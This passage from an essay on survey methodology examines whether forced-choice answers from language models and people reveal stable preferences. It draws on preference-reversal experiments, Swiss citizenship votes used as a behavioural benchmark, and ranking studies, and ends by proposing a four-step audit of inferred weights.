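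In another respect, the measure is too lenient, because a model passes even if its choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average choice shares barely changed from the worst version to the best. Such a model is consistent but insensitive to the quantity that varies. In an exchange-rate study, that insensitivity would produce an extreme rate.

### Position and wording

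Models sometimes choose "A" regardless of which option it labels. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, because the utility model fits much better when they average the two orders, which makes such pairs 50–50.

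A fixed bonus for the first position would explain the same answers. Let d be the score difference between the money and the car, and let h be the bonus for being listed first. The log-odds of choosing the money are d + h when it comes first and d − h when it comes second. If there is little noise, the language model answers "A" in both orders whenever d lies between −h and h. The bonus works like the threshold in a Rao–Kupper model, and the language model may still slightly prefer one option. Averaging the two orders would improve the fit in this case too, so the better fit does not establish that the language model is indifferent.

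Averaging the percentages from the two orders can also hide a real preference. With d = 1 and no position bonus, the model takes the money 73% of the time. With a position bonus of h = 3, it does so 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 55%. The analyst can recover d by averaging the log-odds instead.

Wording is harder to correct for. The *Utility Engineering* prompt describes the options as observations about the world, so a model may treat them as news and infer other things from them. A report that ten people in a poor country received treatment could suggest that the country's health system is improving. The weight on the country would then include the value of that improvement, much as a weight on democracy can include beliefs about wealth. Researchers can check for this by asking models what else they infer from each option.

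Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes to the prompt, including translations, typing errors, different phrasings and different option labels, and the utilities remained highly correlated. But exchange rates can change even when the overall order of outcomes stays much the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed similar across these tasks, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

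The plain question that most studies use may not be a neutral baseline. When Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries on traits such as culture and democracy, all five favored richer Western countries more with the plain question than on average across the tasks.

### Separating habits from preferences

A researcher can distinguish the main explanations by varying the number of lives and the answer format together. Suppose forced choices suggest that a model values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. The table shows what the model would choose under four explanations.

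| Explanation | 10 Japanese or 10 American lives, forced | Same pair, neutral answer allowed | 10 Japanese or 50 American lives, forced | Same pair, neutral answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values lives equally and picks by position | depends on the order | neutral | American | American |
| uses nationality only to break ties | Japanese | neutral | American | American |
| gives nationality a large weight and shows it | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |
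| gives nationality a large weight but has a habit of neutrality | Japanese | neutral | Japanese | neutral |

GPT-4o's answers in the study by Khan and colleagues fit the second and fourth rows. The forced choice between 10 and 50 lives would distinguish these two rows. The original exchange rates suggest a large weight, but they come from fitted curves, so researchers should also report the direct choices between unequal numbers of lives.

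The test needs a control to check how the model uses the neutral answer. If the model is also neutral between saving 10 people and saving 1,000 people from the same country, its neutrality about nationality is weak evidence that it values nationalities equally. Researchers should also vary the wording of the neutral answer and state its consequence, for example that a coin flip will decide which group survives. A model that values people in both groups equally should accept the coin flip when the groups are the same size and reject it when they are not.

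Researchers could run the same test on newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses forced choices to rank people, companies and countries by the preferences of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It presents each pair in both orders and asks for a brief reason before the choice, but it offers no neutral answer, drops refusals and turns off the models' reasoning mode. The published data include the result for each order, so readers can at least count how often reversing the order changed a choice.

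Even a preference that passes these tests may not affect what a model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt directly urged them to make an effort.

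The result is evidence against these utilities motivating models to work harder, but it does not rule out an influence on other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns.

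## Checking inferred weights against other evidence

Weights can fit the choices they came from and still describe the respondents badly. Critics sometimes say that respondents "never held" the weights, which can mean three different things:

- The weights do not predict what people do outside the survey.
- People would reject the weights if they thought about them.
- People had no stable preference before the researcher asked.

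Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. A manager who unknowingly favors tall applicants may do so both in a survey and in real interviews, and be appalled to find out. A smoker's choices between quitting programs may express a sincere, long-standing wish to quit that has no effect on whether they smoke next week. A shopper who has never thought about refrigerators may form a preference during the survey, form the same one again in the store, and be happy with it.

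The three claims also need different evidence. A researcher can test the first against real decisions about the same attributes. To test the second, the researcher has to show people the weights, or what follows from them, and ask whether they agree. To test the third, the researcher has to ask the same question more than once, either in the same form or in a different form that should not change the answer.

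### Preferences constructed while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often build their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had. The best-known experiments concern *preference reversals*, in which someone picks one option in a direct choice but puts a higher price on the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with bets like these:

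| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| safe bet | 12 chips, with probability 11/12 | 24 chips, with probability 1/12 |
| long shot | 79 chips, with probability 2/12 | 5 chips, with probability 10/12 |

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. But when participants named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did.

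An analyst would therefore infer different weights from the choices than from the prices. Slovic and Lichtenstein had already found that the probabilities mattered most when people chose, while the amounts of money mattered most when they set prices. One explanation is *scale compatibility*, which means that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced cash prizes with non-cash prizes such as a week's pass to the local movie theaters, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

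David Grether and Charles Plott, economists who were skeptical of preference reversals, tried to eliminate them by adding incentives and letting people say they were indifferent. Reversals remained common, so the lack of an "equal" answer does not explain them. Later researchers eliminated reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few surveys have similar conditions.

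When people choose between options, they also seem to give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important. In experiments published in 1975, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two were equally good. In a later session they chose between the matched options. If people had used the same weights in both tasks, their choices should have been random, but they weren't. The option that is better on the main attribute does better in choices than in matching tasks, a pattern psychologists call the *prominence effect*. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that ratings fall between choices and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal.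 If judges' choices imply that accuracy counts four times as much as length, part of that ratio may come from asking them to choose.

These experiments show that different methods do not recover one fixed set of weights. They do not show that people have no preferences at all, since someone without any would not reverse so predictably. Humphreys (2025), in *Survey experiments*, notes that a preference can be seen as a property of a person or as a summary of how the person responds to options. If it is a summary, "no preference existed" means little more than that the responses depend on the question. If it is a property, there is still a preference to discover, but preference reversals give no reason to trust choices over prices.

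### Unstable answers

Inconsistent answers don't necessarily show that people had no preference. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated identical two-option questions in 53 surveys and found that an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin flip.

The 23% reversal rate between two askings could come from very different populations. If some respondents choose at random and the rest never change their answer, 46% must be choosing at random. If everyone has a preference but chooses against it 13% of the time, the rate is also 23%. Asking four times would help distinguish these cases, because 17% of people would split their answers two and two in the first population and only 8% in the second.

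Jenke and King reject missing preferences as the main explanation for unstable answers. They report that instability barely drops even when respondents have fixed knowledge of what they prefer, and that better question wording made no significant difference in four randomized comparisons. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decisions, which would make a changed answer weak evidence that someone had no preference.

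Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about people's judgments of chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they argue that some annotators have no view on what they are rating and answer only because the task requires it. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the remaining annotators are right. Inconsistent annotators may have different values or find more of the prompts hard to decide, and removing people at random would also flip some verdicts that had narrow majorities.

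Consistency can be misleading too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person will give the same answer whenever a question is repeated and has a genuine preference, but a developer who meant "emotionally supportive" will mislabel the weight.

### The Swiss citizenship votes

The best evidence that survey choices can predict behavior comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums on immigrants' citizenship applications until 2003. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, then accepted or rejected applicants one at a time by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a benchmark for five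 survey designs. Because they knew what the leaflets said, they could show respondents the same attributes voters saw.

In 2014 Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and randomly assigned each to one of five designs. Respondents saw applicants singly or in pairs, described either in a table (a conjoint) or in a paragraph (a vignette). In four designs they accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to pick one from each pair. Hainmueller and colleagues later repeated the forced-choice design with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

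In the real votes, origin had by far the largest effect. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table compares 21 such effects with the survey estimates. Its last column shows how closely the actual applicants' rejection rates predicted from each survey matched those predicted from the real votes.

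| Survey design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| paired conjoint, accept or reject | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The paper's headline average gap of 2 points comes from the design that let respondents accept or reject both applicants. The gap for forced choice was twice as large. Forced choice reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants very well, but overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. A small average gap was easier to achieve because most of the real effects were close to zero. The correlation is a more demanding test, and forced choice ranked second on it among the five designs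 in the main sample.

The sample mattered at least as much as the format. In the university sample, forced choices showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so an analyst would have missed that penalty, the most important fact about the votes. None of the designs predicted the rejection rate well. The best one predicted about 21%, but voters actually rejected 37%. A forced choice between two applicants always rejects half.

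These results are strong evidence that forced-choice weights can predict behavior. They apply most directly to decisions people make from a short list of facts. Yamamoto told MIT News that real-world decisions have components that surveys lack. An ordinary election has many more of these than a vote based on a leaflet. The match is also some evidence that preferences are stable, because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey. But it shows stability only in the population's average effects, because the study did not follow individual voters.

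The match is weak evidence of what voters endorse. The survey best reproduced the weight on national origin, and the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination on that basis. Some voters would defend that weight and others might be ashamed of it, but both could have voted and answered the survey the same way. If a prejudice affects real votes, a survey has to pick it up to predict them.

A mismatch with behavior can be just as hard to interpret. Humphreys distinguishes the effect of an attribute in a list from the effect of changing that attribute in the world. Suppose voters care only about corruption, and gaining power raises a politician's chance of being corrupt from 20% to 80%. A conjoint experiment that lists both attributes will correctly give power a weight of zero. But a politician who gained power would still lose votes, because corruption would become more likely. Other mismatches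 may come from the survey itself. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, develop a model in which attention and salience can make an attribute's effect larger in the experiment than in real life, reverse its sign, or change which attributes seem most important.

### Choices, rankings and ratings of the same profiles

Researchers rarely have a benchmark as good as the Swiss votes, but they can easily compare answer formats. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) randomly assigned 2,837 people to choose between two imaginary candidates for Congress, rank four, or rank six. Respondents also rated how likely they would be to vote for each candidate, from 0 to 100.

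The format made little difference to the average marginal component effects (AMCEs). Of 20 effects, none differed significantly between choosing from two candidates and ranking four, and only two differed between choosing from two and ranking six. The effects estimated from forced choices correlated at 0.92 with those estimated from ratings.

This agreement is much closer than the casino experiments might suggest. One possible reason is that none of the candidates' attributes was in the same units as the answer, whereas a cash prize is in the same units as the price people set. The same respondents also gave both the choices and the ratings, so some may have tried to be consistent. The correlation also does not reflect the overall size of the effects, so it would still be 1 if every effect were half as large in the ratings as in the choices. Individual answers matched less well, with a correlation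 of 0.47 between people's forced choices and their ratings, partly because a choice between two candidates cannot show degrees of support.

Robinson and colleagues also tested two assumptions behind the use of rankings. The first is *transitivity*, the absence of cycles in a person's preferences. After the main tasks, respondents saw two of their earlier candidates again and chose between them. The second is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. To test it, the researchers added a new candidate to two other earlier ones and asked respondents to rank all three.

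| Main task | Later choice contradicted the earlier order | Order reversed when a third candidate was added |
|---|---|---|
| choose from two | 13% | 19% |
| rank four | 22% | 22% |
| rank six | 22% | 25% |

The first test measures how well a ranking predicts a later direct choice. It is not a pure test of transitivity, because a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. For people who had chosen from two candidates, the test repeated the earlier question.

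Reversals in the second test include the ordinary inconsistency that the first test measures, so the difference between the two columns roughly estimates the effect of adding the third candidate. The difference was six points for people who had chosen from two candidates, zero for those who had ranked four, and three for those who had ranked six. The six points may also reflect the first group's switch from choosing to ranking. Adding an option thus seems to have changed few preferences. However, the new candidates were random, and a third option designed to make one of the others look better would be a harder test. Removing everyone who failed either test left the AMCEs almost unchanged.

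Close agreement about candidates does not guarantee agreement on other subjects. In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) asked 65 people to choose between newspaper pages with different infographics. They warn that forced choice may have exaggerated the importance of the most visible attribute, and that ratings might rank the attributes differently.

### An audit in four steps

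Researchers can build four checks into an ordinary study, and should begin with held-out pairs that separate attributes that usually occur together. For example, weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for length predict that an accurate short answer will beat an inaccurate long one 82% of the time. With 200 independent answers to such pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence against the weights, though it would not show whether the cause was a misattributed weight or an interaction between the attributes.

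Accuracy on these pairs needs to be reported separately. If they make up 5% of the test data, a model that correctly predicts 90% of ordinary choices but only 20% of these still has an overall accuracy of 86.5%. Even a model that predicts these choices well may have a mislabeled weight, because length could be a proxy for a third attribute, such as apparent effort, that also varies with length in the held-out pairs.

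The second check uses *dominated pairs*, in which one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. It only works for attributes where people agree on which direction is better, such as price or accuracy, but not length, because some people prefer short answers. Noise will produce some choices of the worse option, so the check compares how often people pick it with how often the model predicts they will. For example, if commuters give each dollar a weight of 0.50, the model predicts that they will choose a route that costs $1 more and is otherwise identical 38% of the time.

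If many more people than predicted choose the dominated option, they may have been inattentive, misread the attribute or taken a low price as a sign of poor quality. Any of these would undermine the inferred weight on price. If people choose the better option as predicted, that is weaker evidence about the weight, because dominated pairs involve no trade-offs. A respondent who values an hour at $12 and one who values it at $40 will both choose the cheaper of two equally fast routes.

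Next, a random subset of respondents should judge the same profiles in a second format, such as ratings, or pairs with an "equal" answer. Noise may differ between formats, so the comparison should use ratios of weights or the order of attributes instead of raw weights. If accuracy counts four times as much as length in choices but only one and a half times as much in ratings, and the gap is larger than sampling error, the ratio depends partly on the question format. The comparison cannot establish which format is right. For predicting a real decision, the format closest to that decision is usually better, as the Swiss accept-or-reject designs suggest. Agreement between formats is reassuring, but both may share a fault, such as a missing attribute that respondents infer from the others.

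The last check is to show respondents their inferred weights and ask whether they accept them. Few people can evaluate "0.5 for length", so the researcher should describe a trade-off that follows from the weights and show some of the choices used to infer them. Asking in general which attributes matter is a poor substitute, because people's stated priorities were weak predictors of their chatbot ratings. If most respondents reject the trade-off, as visitors to the Moral Machine did when they set the slider for social status to equality, the researcher should not present the weight as something they endorse.

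A person may reject an inferred weight even though it accurately describes their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. These people would sincerely have denied giving position any weight. A person can also reject a weight because the estimate is bad, especially when it comes from only ten or so choices.

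Agreement is even easier to misread. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The swaps were harder to notice because the page did not show the two answers side by side, but a list of inferred weights gives people even less to check against memory.

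A control group can show how strongly respondents' agreement with their inferred weights indicates endorsement. The researcher shows some respondents their own weights and others a version with the weights of two attributes exchanged. If 80% accept their own weights and 75% accept the altered ones, agreement is almost no evidence of endorsement. This check should come at the end of the study, because false feedback can change what people want. Wu cites experiments in which people whose choice between faces had been swapped carried the swap into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Researchers who use altered weights should tell respondents afterward what they changed.
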